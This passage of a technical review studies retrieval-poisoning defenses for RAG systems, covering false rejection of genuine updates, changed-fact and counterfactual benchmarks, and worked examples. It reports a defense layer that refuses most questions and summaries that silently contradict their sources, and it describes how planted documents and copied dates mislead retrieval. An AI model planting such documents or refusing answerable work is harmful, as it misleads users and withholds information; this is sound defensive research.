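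The 6.5-point loss is poor evidence against the memory check, because RobustRAG has no memory check and lost 10.8 points in the same row. Both methods may have lost accuracy because the prompt included last year's answer, which is out of date more often than not. With Grok-4-fast, however, RobustRAG gained 6 points and ReliabilityRAG gained 8.5, and only the method that compares documents with the model's own knowledge lost accuracy.

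Grok-4-fast is also the newest of the three models, which fits the concern that newer models will reject documents more confidently. But the benchmark reverses the usual situation, in which documents are newer than the model's training data. The years the paper mentions run from 2015 to 2021, and all three models finished training later. Because the questions don't include the year, a model that names the current president when given pages from 2015 is right about the present but scored as wrong. A defense that favors memory will lose points on such questions, though memory would usually be the better source for a user asking today. Plain RAG with Grok-4-fast, at 44.2%, may have lost points for the same reason.

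These results therefore measure whether a system follows its documents when they disagree with its memory, not how it handles facts that have recently changed. The effect could be smaller for real updates, because recent pages often mention the change, or larger, because fewer pages cover new facts.

Astute RAG's check helped under attack. With DeepSeek and all earlier pages, a false page at rank 1 reduced plain RAG's accuracy to 25.7%, and plain RAG gave the attacker's answer on 53.2% of questions. Astute RAG answered 47.9% correctly, with an attack success rate of 16.6%. RobustRAG answered 45.0% correctly, and the attack succeeded on 34.3%. RADAR had the highest accuracy, 63.6%, with an attack success rate of 17.5%. Astute RAG's check therefore added 22 points with DeepSeek under attack, although it had lowered accuracy by 19 points with another model in clean conditions.

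### Astute RAG on news questions

Without varying the year, Chen and colleagues also tested the defenses on RealTimeQA, which contains questions about current news, and on NQ and TriviaQA. With DeepSeek, ten retrieved documents and no attack, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Method | RealTimeQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 75.0 | 70.2 | 76.2 |
| Astute RAG | 35.0 | 27.4 | 45.2 |
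| InstructRAG | 73.0 | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| RobustRAG | 69.0 | 61.6 | 60.6 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 75.0 | 67.4 | 71.0 |
| RADAR | 75.0 | 67.0 | 71.6 |

Astute RAG scored 40 points below plain RAG on RealTimeQA, which covers the news, but it also scored 43 points lower on NQ and 31 lower on TriviaQA, which cover settled facts. The NQ and TriviaQA results contradict both earlier papers, in which Astute RAG beat plain RAG on NQ with every model tested. Something other than changed facts must have lowered its scores here. DeepSeek may have answered in a format that the scorer didn't recognize, or it may often have declined to answer. The method works reasonably well with the same model elsewhere in the paper, where it leads on long biographies written from Wikipedia pages and scores 73.5% on the benchmark of changing answers.

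A comparison across models is more informative. Chen and colleagues don't report clean scores for GPT-4o and Grok-4-fast on these three sets, but they report a test with one injected instruction at the last of ten ranks. Astute RAG almost always ignored it, so the test is close to a clean one for that method. Each cell gives Astute RAG's accuracy first, then RobustRAG's.

| Model | RealTimeQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
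|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23 / 69 | 22.2 / 60.2 | 39.6 / 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35 / 74 | 43.4 / 62.0 | 65.2 / 69.0 |
| Grok-4-fast | 18 / 56 | 52.4 / 57.0 | 70.8 / 69.0 |

Astute RAG comes close to RobustRAG on trivia with GPT-4o and Grok-4-fast, and on NQ with Grok-4-fast. On the news questions, it trails by 38 to 46 points with all three models. A general fault in the setup should lower accuracy on all three question sets, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek. False rejections would produce a gap only on the news questions, and this pattern is the paper's most suggestive evidence that a memory-based defense loses accuracy on time-sensitive questions in particular.

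This evidence is not proof. The RealTimeQA scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a sample of only 100 questions, although gaps this large would hold up even with so few. A larger problem is that Chen and colleagues report no score without retrieval on any dataset, so we don't know whether the models had wrong answers to these news questions, had no answers, or already knew the right ones. The paper that introduced RealTimeQA was published in 2023. If the questions are about that old, they date from before or near the end of training for all three models, and none of them is strictly a changed fact.

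RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG did much better on RealTimeQA. ReliabilityRAG matched plain RAG exactly with both 10 and 50 documents, while RobustRAG lost 6 points with 10 and 4 with 50. InstructRAG lost 2 points with 10 documents but 13 with 50. The comparison includes neither TrustRAG nor filters based on the language model's attention to each document.

### How RADAR keeps or drops its previous answer

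RADAR also has a memory, but it stores the system's previous answer rather than what the model learned in training. This makes RADAR a useful contrast, because the system can update that memory as facts change.

For each retrieved page, the model first writes a short answer from that page alone. A smaller model then scores how strongly each pair of answers agrees or conflicts, and an algorithm divides the pages into a reliable and an unreliable set at the lowest total cost. Separating pages that agree is costly, and so is keeping a page that conflicts with widely supported ones. Last year's answer takes part as if it were one more page. Its weight is

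S = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)),

where π is how well the old answer agreed with the pages it came from, and L is how well it agrees with the new ones. If π is 0.8 and L is 0.2, S is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16), or 0.5. An old answer with strong support last year thus keeps a middling weight even when the new pages give it little. At L = 0.1 the weight drops to 0.31. RADAR computes a second number in the same way from the conflicts, which counts towards dropping the old answer.

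The version with this memory scored 74.0% on the changing answers with DeepSeek, and the version without it scored 54.1%. Chen and colleagues credit the difference to the design for changing evidence. But the version with memory also has a final-answer prompt that forbids the model to correct or question the selected answers, "even if you believe it may be outdated". This keeps the model from relying on what it learned in training, which would help a great deal on a benchmark where 2015 pages are supposed to override that knowledge. An old answer that is wrong for two years out of three seems less likely to explain the 20-point gap. Testing a version with the old answer but without the instruction would separate the two effects.

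In one failure the paper lists, RADAR rejected a true update. The question asked who won the "FIFA Men's World Cup", and the expected answer was Barcelona for 2015 and Real Madrid for 2016. In 2016 only one page contained the new answer, at rank 2, and the attack placed a false page at rank 1. RADAR filtered out the true page and kept the old answer. In the other failure, about the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, many pages clearly stated only Maria Ressa's award, so RADAR rejected the complete answer, which also named Dmitry Muratov. Chen and colleagues explain both cases by RADAR's assumption that genuine pages form the largest group in agreement. That assumption fails when correct new evidence is scarce, so even defenses that don't rely on the model's training can have this problem.

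The World Cup question also shows how easily such a benchmark can contain errors. It confuses the men's World Cup with the Club World Cup, which Barcelona and Real Madrid won in those years. National teams play in the men's World Cup, and Germany had last won it in 2014. A system that corrected the mistake would lose points on the benchmark.

### Refusals and approved lists in a building-regulation system

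A defense can also lose correct answers by making the system refuse to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested three layers of defense in all eight combinations, three times each, on 150 questions about UK building standards. The thesis used one language model and LightRAG, a system that retrieves both passages and facts from an automatically built graph. None of the layers consults the model's memory, so the clean losses reported earlier have other causes. One version of the approved-list filter lost 32 points because of its path through the graph, and the citation check at the answer-writing stage lost 58 to 74 points through refusals.

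The citation check uses a classifier to decide whether the evidence cited in an answer supports each sentence, contradicts it or does neither. If the classifier cannot confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer or gives a cautious reply. Under attack, the combinations with this layer refused 69% to 80% of the questions. In the main experiment, the classifier never found a contradiction, only sentences it could not confirm, so the layer stopped true and false answers for the same reason, without identifying which were false.

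Wrong answers from outdated memory are easy to confuse with false rejections by a memory check, because both lower clean accuracy. The remedies differ, however. A better classifier or a looser threshold might recover most of the refused answers, but a system with outdated memory answers wrongly with no sign of doubt. In the thesis, accuracy among the answered questions fell by 21.6 points under poisoning, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points, so users could not have identified the wrong answers by their tone.

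In a second round of experiments, the thesis removed a real amendment to the regulations from the approved list and asked 20 questions that depended on it. This was the closest thing in this literature to a genuine update under a working defense. As expected, the filter withheld the amendment's passages as it would a planted document's, but accuracy did not measurably fall.

The genuine amendment survived the filter because LightRAG had already copied its wording into the graph's descriptions of entities and relationships, which don't record which document they came from. In 14 of the 16 checkable cases in the thesis, the wording reached the model by that route. The planted text used the same route, so a filter that blocked it would stop the attack but also reject the amendment.

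Twenty questions are also too few to rule out a substantial loss. If the filter had turned five right answers into wrong ones and corrected none, accuracy would have dropped 25 points, but a two-sided McNemar test would give p = 0.06, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

The graph layer checks facts against an anchor table, a frozen list of values extracted from the official text. When an amendment changes the minimum width of a staircase, the table still holds the old width, so the genuine new value looks like a planted one. An operator can correct the table, which is much easier than retraining a model, but only if somebody knows that the rule has changed. The thesis therefore recommends that organizations admit amendments through an authenticated process before indexing, and that every answer give the instrument, edition and commencement date it relies on. The tested system did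 not name the right instrument for either of the two questions that asked which one a value belongs to.

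## How can a test set be built from facts that have changed?

To measure how much accuracy a memory-based defense loses on changed facts, a tester needs questions for which the model still gives the old answer from memory, documents that contain the new answer, and a record of when each answer changed. Published sets of time-sensitive questions supply some of this, but several omit the old answer. A set made for one model also won't work for a newer model trained on the new answers.

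### How existing sets are made and updated

For *RealTime QA* (2022), Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from news quizzes by CNN, USA Today and The Week. They posted the questions every Saturday, along with the news articles that a Google search returned at that moment. They gathered 1,470 questions in the year to June 2023 and also released 2,886 older ones. The answers need no revision, because each question is tied to the week it was asked. But many of the questions concern something that has just happened for the first time, so the model has no old answer in memory. About 12% need no recent information, such as a question about the year Internet Explorer first appeared, asked in the week Microsoft retired it.

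FreshQA's maintainers revise its answers as facts change. In *FreshLLMs* (2023), Vu, Iyyer and colleagues collected 600 questions in four equal groups: those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those with a false premise. For each question they recorded the year of the last change, a source and the expected date of the next review. They leave out questions whose answers change more than once a week, and they advise testing on the newest version. *HalluLens* (2025) uses FreshQA rather than RealTimeQA because FreshQA's maintainers update it more regularly.

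Neither set includes outdated answers, according to a comparison in *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), but *HoH*'s own benchmark does. *HoH* compares monthly copies of Wikipedia sentence by sentence, using the kind of algorithm that programmers use to compare versions of code. A small model trained on 2,000 hand-labeled sentence pairs discards edits that don't change a fact, with 96.8% accuracy. A language model then writes a question, a current answer and an outdated answer from each remaining pair, and the two sentences are kept as evidence. If the fact changes again, the old answer stays in the record, marked as outdated. *Carpe Diem* (2023) had used a similar method for changes such as Azerbaijan's move from 88th to 91st on the Human Development Index.

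Three sets from 2026 take different routes:

- Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, built theirs around one event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and its 10,035 wards to 3,321. Templates turn the official conversion table into questions, most of which store the old answer wherever it differs, and places that the reform left alone serve as controls.
- Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, store each fact as a subject, a relation, a value and a date. Their facts run from January 2024 to October 2025.
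- RT-QA, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), stores a script with each question instead of an answer. The script visits a website on the day of the test and computes the answer.

PAT-Questions, which *RARE* (2025) describes, refreshes its answers with queries to Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers edit.

| Set | Size | How it stays current | Old answers |
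|---|---|---|---|
| RealTimeQA | 1,470 questions by June 2023 | About 30 new questions a week | Not stored |
| FreshQA | 600 questions | People revise the answers | Not stored |
| PAT-Questions | 6,172 questions | Wikidata queries refresh the answers | Not stored |
| HoH | 96,124 questions, 219,463 documents | Monthly comparison of Wikipedia copies | Stored with the old sentence |
| ViAdminShift | 7,995 questions | Fixed at 1 July 2025, with later versions planned | Stored |
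| Liu and colleagues' set | Facts from ten subject areas | Fixed period, to October 2025 | Stored as dated facts |
| RT-QA | 320 questions | A script computes the answer on the day | Not stored |

HoH and ViAdminShift come closest to what a test of false rejection needs.

### Collecting facts with two dated values

Each fact needs a record of its subject, the relation, the old and new values, a source for both values, the date the change became public, and the date it took effect. The first date is needed to judge whether a model could have known about the change, and the second to determine which answer is correct on the day of the test. For example, Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the merger of provinces on 12 June 2025, almost three weeks before it took effect, so a model whose training ended in between could have learned about the new map while the old one was still correct.

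Wikidata is a convenient source of candidate facts, and the open tool *WiDiff* (2026) extracts its complete edit history. The most useful changes are those *WikiFactDiff* (2024) calls ReplaceObject, where a new value replaces an obsolete one. Adding a player to a team is less useful because it doesn't contradict what a model learned about the other players.

Edit histories can mislead because some edits are mistakes or vandalism and others come years late. *WiDiff* treats an edit as reverted if a later one restores the earlier value within four weeks, so a tester should wait that long or confirm the change elsewhere. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that about 75% of its headquarters questions from Wikidata had outdated answers. Roku, for example, was still listed in Los Gatos, though it had moved to San Jose in 2019. If an editor corrected that entry in 2026, the history would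 show a 2026 change, though most models would already have learned of the move in training. The dates should therefore come from reports of the event.

A fact can also change back to an earlier value. In Liu and colleagues' data, the world's richest person in 2024 and 2025 is Elon Musk, then Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos, Arnault, Musk, Larry Ellison for a day, and Musk again. A model with an old memory of Musk would be right by luck. In a similar example from Vu and colleagues, *Succession* had won both the most recent Emmy for best drama and the one in 2020. The test set should leave out any fact whose new value was also correct at some earlier time.

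The wording of the question also matters. "Who was Apple's chief executive in 2026?" has two right answers, and "Who is Apple's new chief executive?" reveals that something has changed. Users mostly type "Who runs Apple?", and the answer depends on when they ask. *CRAG* (2024), a general RAG benchmark, determines the correct answer by the time of the query. *TimelyRAG* (2026) has 12,000 synthetic questions about regulations and stores each with a query time and the identifiers of the documents valid at that time. A changed-fact set can keep the plain question and store the same two items with it.

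Every changed fact also needs a control, such as the name of a chief executive who has stayed in the job at another large company. If the controls match the changed facts in form and subject, a difference in scores is less likely to come from the type of question.

### Freezing a collection that holds old and new documents

A live search engine returns different pages each week, so two systems tested a month apart would not see the same evidence. *DRAGOn* (2025), a benchmark of Russian news, notes this problem and also that a static benchmark can end up in later training data. It therefore uses a collection that its maintainers update regularly. A comparison of defenses also needs the collection to stay fixed within each round of tests. The thesis on building regulations registered every document with a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. It also fixed its questions before the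 first attack and ran each attack on a separate copy of the index.

The collection must contain old documents as well as new ones, because a search finds both after a real change. The old ones should be genuine documents that were correct when written. In HoH's simulated search engine, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ranking newer documents higher cut the outdated share to 50%, but it also cut the current share to 70%.

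Outdated documents lower accuracy even without a defense. When Llama 3.1 70B received one current passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered 93.0% of HoH's questions correctly. Adding one outdated passage reduced this to 80.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 53.7%. If outdated documents outnumber new ones, as they will soon after most changes, plain RAG may get many questions wrong, and a tester who looked only at the defended system would blame the defense. It helps to log how many retrieved documents give each value and to report accuracy separately for questions where most of them give the old one. The search stage can make the imbalance worse. An, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *FRESCO* that re-rankers, which reorder search results, strongly favor older documents with richer text, even obsolete ones.

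The order of the passages should be the same for every system. When given one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.1% with the current one first and 75.1% with it last. The Qwen model scored 42.1% with the current passage first and 70.0% with it last.

HoH's collection would probably overstate TrustRAG's accuracy loss. Its old documents are mostly earlier versions of the same articles, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, so an old passage and its replacement may differ by a few words. TrustRAG's filter looks for nearly identical documents and would probably discard both. It would be less likely to discard ordinary web pages from different years, which differ much more.

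### Checking that the model holds the old value

Next, the tester asks the model each question without documents, to find the facts for which it gives the old value. The tester keeps these and drops the facts whose new value the model already knows and those it knows nothing about. A plain question doesn't reliably separate these cases.

Phan and Nguyen asked each question in three ways: plainly, with an "as of" date after the reform, and with a phrase that named the reform. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the old addresses when the question named the reform. At least 20 of the 67 models passed. Fourteen of those 20 answered at most 11% of the plain questions with only the new province, but some models reached 100% when the question included a date. A tester who asked only the plain questions would conclude that these models had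 never learned about the reform.

Naming the event causes the opposite error. One model that failed the test, MiniMax-M3, went from 0% to 43% correct when the question mentioned a reorganization. Phan and Nguyen attribute this to guessing a plausible merger partner, because the model scored 8% or less when the question gave only a date. Giving only a date is safer, but dated questions also missed some of what models knew. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the new province for 20% of dated questions and 78% of questions that named the reform.

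Using the plain and dated versions together, the tester can sort the facts for one model.

| Plain question | Dated question | What to do with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | Old value | Main test: the model's memory is outdated |
| Old value | New value | Report separately: the model learned the change but doesn't use it by default |
| New value | New value | Leave out: the model knows the change |
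| No answer, or some other value | No answer, or some other value | Report separately: the model has a gap |

Facts in the second row could still cause a conflict in Astute RAG or TrustRAG. Neither method's prompt includes the date, so the memory passage would probably hold the old value, but the model may accept the new document more easily. When ViAdminShift tested models with old and new passages together, seven small models that did not know about the reform gave outdated answers to 14–30% of questions, while five that did know gave outdated answers to at most 5%. The two groups also differed in size and provider, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

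A third check is to run the defense's own memory prompt and read the passage it produces, which shows directly whether the old value enters the comparison with the documents. Each check should be run several times. When Phan and Nguyen ran 80 questions three times each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the same label all three times on only 56% of them.

### Why each model needs its own set

*EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts by three dates: an early date, the model's training cutoff and the day of the test. Facts are stable if they stayed the same throughout, evolved if they had an established early value that later changed, and uncharted if they first appeared after the cutoff. The dates can be adjusted to re-sort the same facts for a model with a later cutoff, whose training data may include changes that an earlier model missed.

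Published cutoffs are a weak guide to what a model knows. Vu and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had seen material from after their stated cutoffs, and many developers don't publish cutoffs at all. Liu and colleagues assume that every model they evaluate stopped learning before 2024, but such an assumption can fail quickly. Vietnam's reform took place near the end of the period they cover, and the nine newest of 13 Claude models knew about it. The four oldest gave the new province for at most 5% of old addresses, however the question was worded.

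The effect on a measured loss is easy to write down. Let e be the share of a set's changed facts that a newer model already knows, L the defense's loss on the facts that are still outdated, and K its loss on those the model knows. The measured loss is

(1 − e) · L + e · K.

If K is near zero, the measured loss shrinks as e rises, even though the defense rejects true corrections as often as before. A paper that tested a new model on an old test set could report the smaller loss as an improvement.

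Testers can detect the problem by measuring the no-retrieval score again whenever the model changes. This score should be close to zero on facts the model gets wrong from memory. If it rises above a few percent, or the dated question starts to produce new values, the facts need sorting again. Every result should include the exact model name, the date of the memory check, the date of the document snapshot, the date of the most recent change in the set, and any date in the prompt. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a helpful format that lists, beside each dated claim (such as Chelsea's victory in the Club World Cup on 13 July 2025), the models for which the claim is new.

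Models accessed through an online service need extra care. Phan and Nguyen warn that a provider can change the model without changing its name, and that some providers insert the current date into the prompt. Through one reseller, GPT-5.5 gave the correct date in all seven trials, though the test prompt didn't include it. Asking a model for today's date is a quick way to check whether the provider inserts it.

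### Which systems to run, and on which questions

The basic design compares three systems (the model without retrieval, plain RAG and defended RAG) under three conditions (unchanged facts, changed facts, and the same changed facts with planted documents). The planted documents should give a value that is neither the old one nor the new one. If they gave the old value, such as Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive, an answer of "Tim Cook" could come from the attack or from the model's memory. Adding a fourth system, the defense without its memory passage, isolates the effect of the memory check.

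| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No retrieval: changed against unchanged facts | Whether the memory check sorted the facts correctly |
| Plain RAG against no retrieval, changed facts | How much correct information the documents supply |
| Defended against plain RAG, unchanged facts | Costs that don't depend on outdated memory, such as refusals |
| Defended against plain RAG, changed facts | The total cost of the defense when documents correct the model |
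| Defense with and without its memory passage, changed facts | The part of that cost that comes from the memory passage |
| Defended against plain RAG, changed facts with planted documents | The protection left when the model's memory is wrong |

A wrong answer counts as a false rejection only if the system retrieved the new document. In RealTimeQA's first six weeks, the best system answered 52% of questions correctly, got 34% wrong because of retrieval, and got 13% wrong because it misread the retrieved articles. A tester can log whether any retrieved document contains the new value and report questions with and without such a document separately. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) also includes a run in which the model receives the correct documents directly. If a defense does well in that run but badly with a real search, the search is the more likely cause.

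### Scoring answers that name both values

A scorer that looks for the new name marks both "John Ternus, who succeeded Tim Cook" and "Tim Cook, though John Ternus may take over" correct, although the second gives the outdated answer. If the answer key also lists Cook as an accepted alternative, perhaps because somebody added the new name without deleting the old one, the scorer marks "Tim Cook" alone correct as well.

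In ViAdminShift, the scoring rule could change a score greatly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province for 2% of the plain questions about old addresses, but 86% of its answers mentioned it somewhere. Most of its answers gave the old province and then added that it had changed. Phan and Nguyen therefore label each answer as correct, outdated, both, or other, and split the "both" answers by which name comes first. This rule still undercounts answers that end on the new name. When Phan and Nguyen read a sample by hand, they judged that about a third of the answers labeled "old name first" committed to the new one.

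A test of defenses should also have labels for the attacker's value and for refusals, and a person should read the answers that name both values. The count should exclude questions that contain the new answer. In 779 of ViAdminShift's questions, a model could copy the new ward name from the old address.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester collects 320 changes that took effect between June and September 2026 and uses a model that finished training in the spring. For 200 of them, the model answers both the plain and the dated question with the old value. It gives no answer or some other value for 74, gives inconsistent answers for 32, and already gives the new value for 14 because those changes became public early. The tester keeps the first 200 and adds 200 unchanged facts that the model answered correctly during the check.

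The retriever returns five documents per question. For each changed fact, the attack plants three documents that give a third value. Each cell gives the percentage of 200 answers.

| System | Unchanged: correct | Changed: new / old / other | Changed, with planted documents: new / old / attacker's / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 94 | 1 / 95 / 4 | 1 / 95 / 0 / 4 |
| Plain RAG | 91 | 74 / 17 / 9 | 28 / 5 / 62 / 5 |
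| Defended RAG | 93 | 46 / 48 / 6 | 39 / 52 / 3 / 6 |
| Defended RAG, no memory passage | 88 | 64 / 26 / 10 | 31 / 20 / 40 / 9 |

The no-retrieval row confirms that the sorting worked. The defense gains 2 points on unchanged facts and loses 28 on changed ones. It still loses 10 points on changed facts without the memory passage, so the other 18 come from adding the passage.

The defense reduces attack success from 62% to 3%, but correct answers under attack rise only from 28% to 39%. Just over half of users get the outdated answer.

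The log shows that the retriever found a document with the new value for 160 of the 200 changed facts.

| System | New document retrieved (160): correct | New document not retrieved (40): correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 146 (91%) | 2 (5%) |
| Defended RAG | 91 (57%) | 1 (3%) |

The defended system got 108 of the 200 questions wrong, but in 39 of those cases the search had found no new document for it to reject. On questions where the search did find one, the system's accuracy was 34 points below that of plain RAG. This gap is the closest measure of the harm from false rejection. It is larger than the 28-point gap in the main table because the main table also includes questions where the search failed.

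A year later, the operator switches to a newer model and runs the same 200 questions. Without retrieval, the new model answers 140 of the questions about changed facts correctly and gives outdated answers to the other 60, so e is 0.7. If the defense still loses 28 points on those 60 and nothing on the rest, the measured loss is 0.3 × 28, or 8.4 points. The no-retrieval score on changed facts has risen from 1% to about 70%, so the operator can see that the test set is out of date. Sorting the facts again would leave only 60 usable questions, so the operator would also need to collect more recent changes.

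## What can counterfactual test sets show about a defense?

Real changes in facts are slow to collect, and every new model's training data already includes some of them. Testers can avoid both problems by altering documents. They take a question that the model answers correctly from memory and change the answer in a document, so that the document conflicts with the model's memory. Questions paired with such documents form a counterfactual test set. But the altered documents are false, so it is no longer obvious what a good defense should do with them.

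### How these sets are made

The most popular method is entity substitution, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, and replaces every mention of the answer in the source passage. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 then names Taiwan instead. The program offers four kinds of replacement, shown here for a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven:

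- another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant;
- a person of chosen popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, such as John Wayne;
- an answer of the wrong type, such as the United Nations;
- another name for the same person, such as Simon Peter, which creates no conflict.

The team graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind. Same-type replacements were fluent in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the original passages, so a defense that only discards clumsy text could appear to detect falsehoods.

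Their main measure covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. If p_o is the share of replies that still give the original answer after the change, and p_s the share that give the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

With T5, a model family of that period, the ratio on familiar questions rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, which were common. Even replacing a person's name with another name for the same person produced such replies at least 15% of the time.

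In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also varied how wrong the document is. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug dosages, sports records and news. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and altered names to three degrees, changing "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". Models adopted the document's value less often when it was further from their own answer and when they had given their own answer with high probability.

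ClashEval also includes questions where the model is wrong and the unaltered document is right, so it can show what happens when a model trusts its memory more. Wu and colleagues tried a simple rule that takes the model's answers with and without the document, ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers of the same kind, and keeps the answer with the higher rank. The published error rates are shares of all conflicts. Without the rule, they are half the rates within each kind of conflict, as they would be if the two kinds were equally common. The table therefore doubles the published rates for the rule.

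| Model (2024) | Accuracy on all conflicts | Memory right: misled by the altered document | Memory wrong: kept the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% → 75% | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% → 70% | 63% → 22% | 6% → 29% |
| Llama 3 | 50% → 65% | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% |

On ClashEval, a small memory-based defense raised Llama 3's accuracy by 15 points but made it reject genuine documents about nine times as often. Averaging accuracy over cases where the document is wrong and cases where the model's memory is wrong can hide those extra rejections. They could be more frequent on facts that have changed, because many of ClashEval's questions ask about things the models don't know. On its news questions, for example, the six models scored between 6% and 11% without the article and at least 90% with it.

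*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on facts they know well. Its benchmark, ConFiQA, uses Wikidata facts about the subjects of heavily visited Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 wrote a truthful description of each subject, and the team then swapped in the false value, so GPT-4 could not dispute it in the text. ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions. Questions in the first set depend on a single altered fact, those in the second on a chain of facts with one altered, and those in the third on a chain with every fact altered. On the single-fact questions, GPT-4o gave the altered answer 12.1% of the time and the true one 56.7%. Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model, gave the altered answer 61.5% of the time and the true one 25.6%.

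*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2024) has about 4,900 questions in three tasks. In 2,400 of them the passage lacks the answer, in 1,500 two passages disagree, and in 1,000 the passage contradicts common knowledge. Each passage in the last task is several paragraphs of evidence that a language model invented for a wrong answer to a school science question, such as that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage. When given the passage and instructed to use nothing else, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample.

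These scores come from models at least two years old, but two preprints from October 2026 find the same behavior in newer ones. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 open-weight models on PFaithBench, a benchmark that includes ConFiQA questions with both original and altered passages. To score, a model has to answer correctly when the passage contains the answer and abstain when the team has removed it. Gemma 4 31B scored 70.7% with the original passages and 34.8% with the altered ones. Qwen3.6 27B, with its reasoning mode off, fell from 67.4% to 36.9%.

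Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair share a template and differ only in whether the central claim agrees with models' priors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported about 99% of the claims that agreed as written, but 66.7% of those that conflicted. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 7 percentage points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 26 with the 70-billion-parameter one. In the worst failure the researchers recorded, the summary states the opposite of the source without any warning, so the reader cannot tell that it contradicts the document.

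### The same answer can pass one test and fail another

If a system reads the passage about magnetic wood and answers that wood is not magnetic, FaithEval marks the answer wrong because the system ignored its document. In a poisoning test, the passage would count as an attack and the same answer as a successful defense. GPT-4o's poor faithfulness score of 47.5% would also be its attack success rate in such a test.

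The same reversal applies to training. Bi and colleagues trained models to prefer replies that follow the altered passage, which raised the share of altered answers from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2 7B on ConFiQA's single facts. They count this as an improvement, and it would be for a company whose documents are all reliable. For an operator worried about poisoning, it means the model gives the false answer about three times as often. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that when a name replaced a number or date, their model ignored the absurd passage at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They remarked that this might partly protect against poisoned collections.

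Two teams have scored the same FaithEval questions by different rules. When two passages disagree, Ming and colleagues instruct the model to answer "conflict". In the MADAM-RAG paper, Wang and colleagues treat the altered passage as misinformation and accept only the original answer. Under this rule, Astute RAG scored 44.6% with Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 38.5% for plain RAG. A defense that always discarded the altered passage and gave the original answer would score 100% under Wang and colleagues' rule and 0% under Ming and colleagues' rule.

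Both rules have drawbacks in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues used altered clinical trial evidence to build questions about which treatment works better, to test how models behave when following the evidence conflicts with their knowledge or safety rules. Some evaluators avoid such conflicts. The model report *Thomson* (2026), for example, uses the 3,900 FaithEval questions with missing or inconsistent information, whose expected answers are easier to defend, and omits the 1,000 that contradict common knowledge.

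For a memory-based defense, a score on altered documents measures how strongly the system favors its memory over those documents. Whether it should do so depends on what the altered documents represent.

### Why the text may not be enough

One could hope that a good defense would tell the difference by itself, by accepting a genuine correction and rejecting a planted lie. A short argument from probability shows the difficulty. Let P stand for a poisoned document and U for a genuine update, and suppose a defense observes some signal in the text. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

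odds of P against U after the signal = [Pr(signal | P) / Pr(signal | U)] × odds of P against U before it.

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the signal occurs in poisoned documents as in genuine updates. If it is 1, the signal does not change the odds.

Suppose a defense uses disagreement with the model's memory as its signal, and the model holds an outdated answer to a question. As in the Apple example, a genuine update and a planted document with some other new name both contradict the model. The probability of disagreement is therefore close to 1 for both documents, and so is the ratio of the two probabilities. An attacker who wants to keep the outdated answer in circulation has an even easier task, since a document repeating that answer agrees with the model's memory.

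A claim to be recent is no more reliable. Genuine updates often carry a date, but an attacker can add one too. The same is true of any feature of the text that an attacker can easily copy, and its ratio will move towards 1 once attackers start copying it. Some attacks do leave traces, such as several near-identical passages, and a filter can use these for as long as attacks keep leaving them.

Disagreement with the model still separates poisoned documents from ordinary ones, so rejecting documents that contradict the model can look very effective. Suppose a system retrieves 1,000 documents, of which 950 report unchanged facts, 40 are genuine updates and 10 are planted, and that 2% of the 950 contradict the model for other reasons. Rejecting every contradiction removes all 10 planted documents and only 19 ordinary ones, but it also removes all 40 updates. A test collection without updates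 would not show that last loss.

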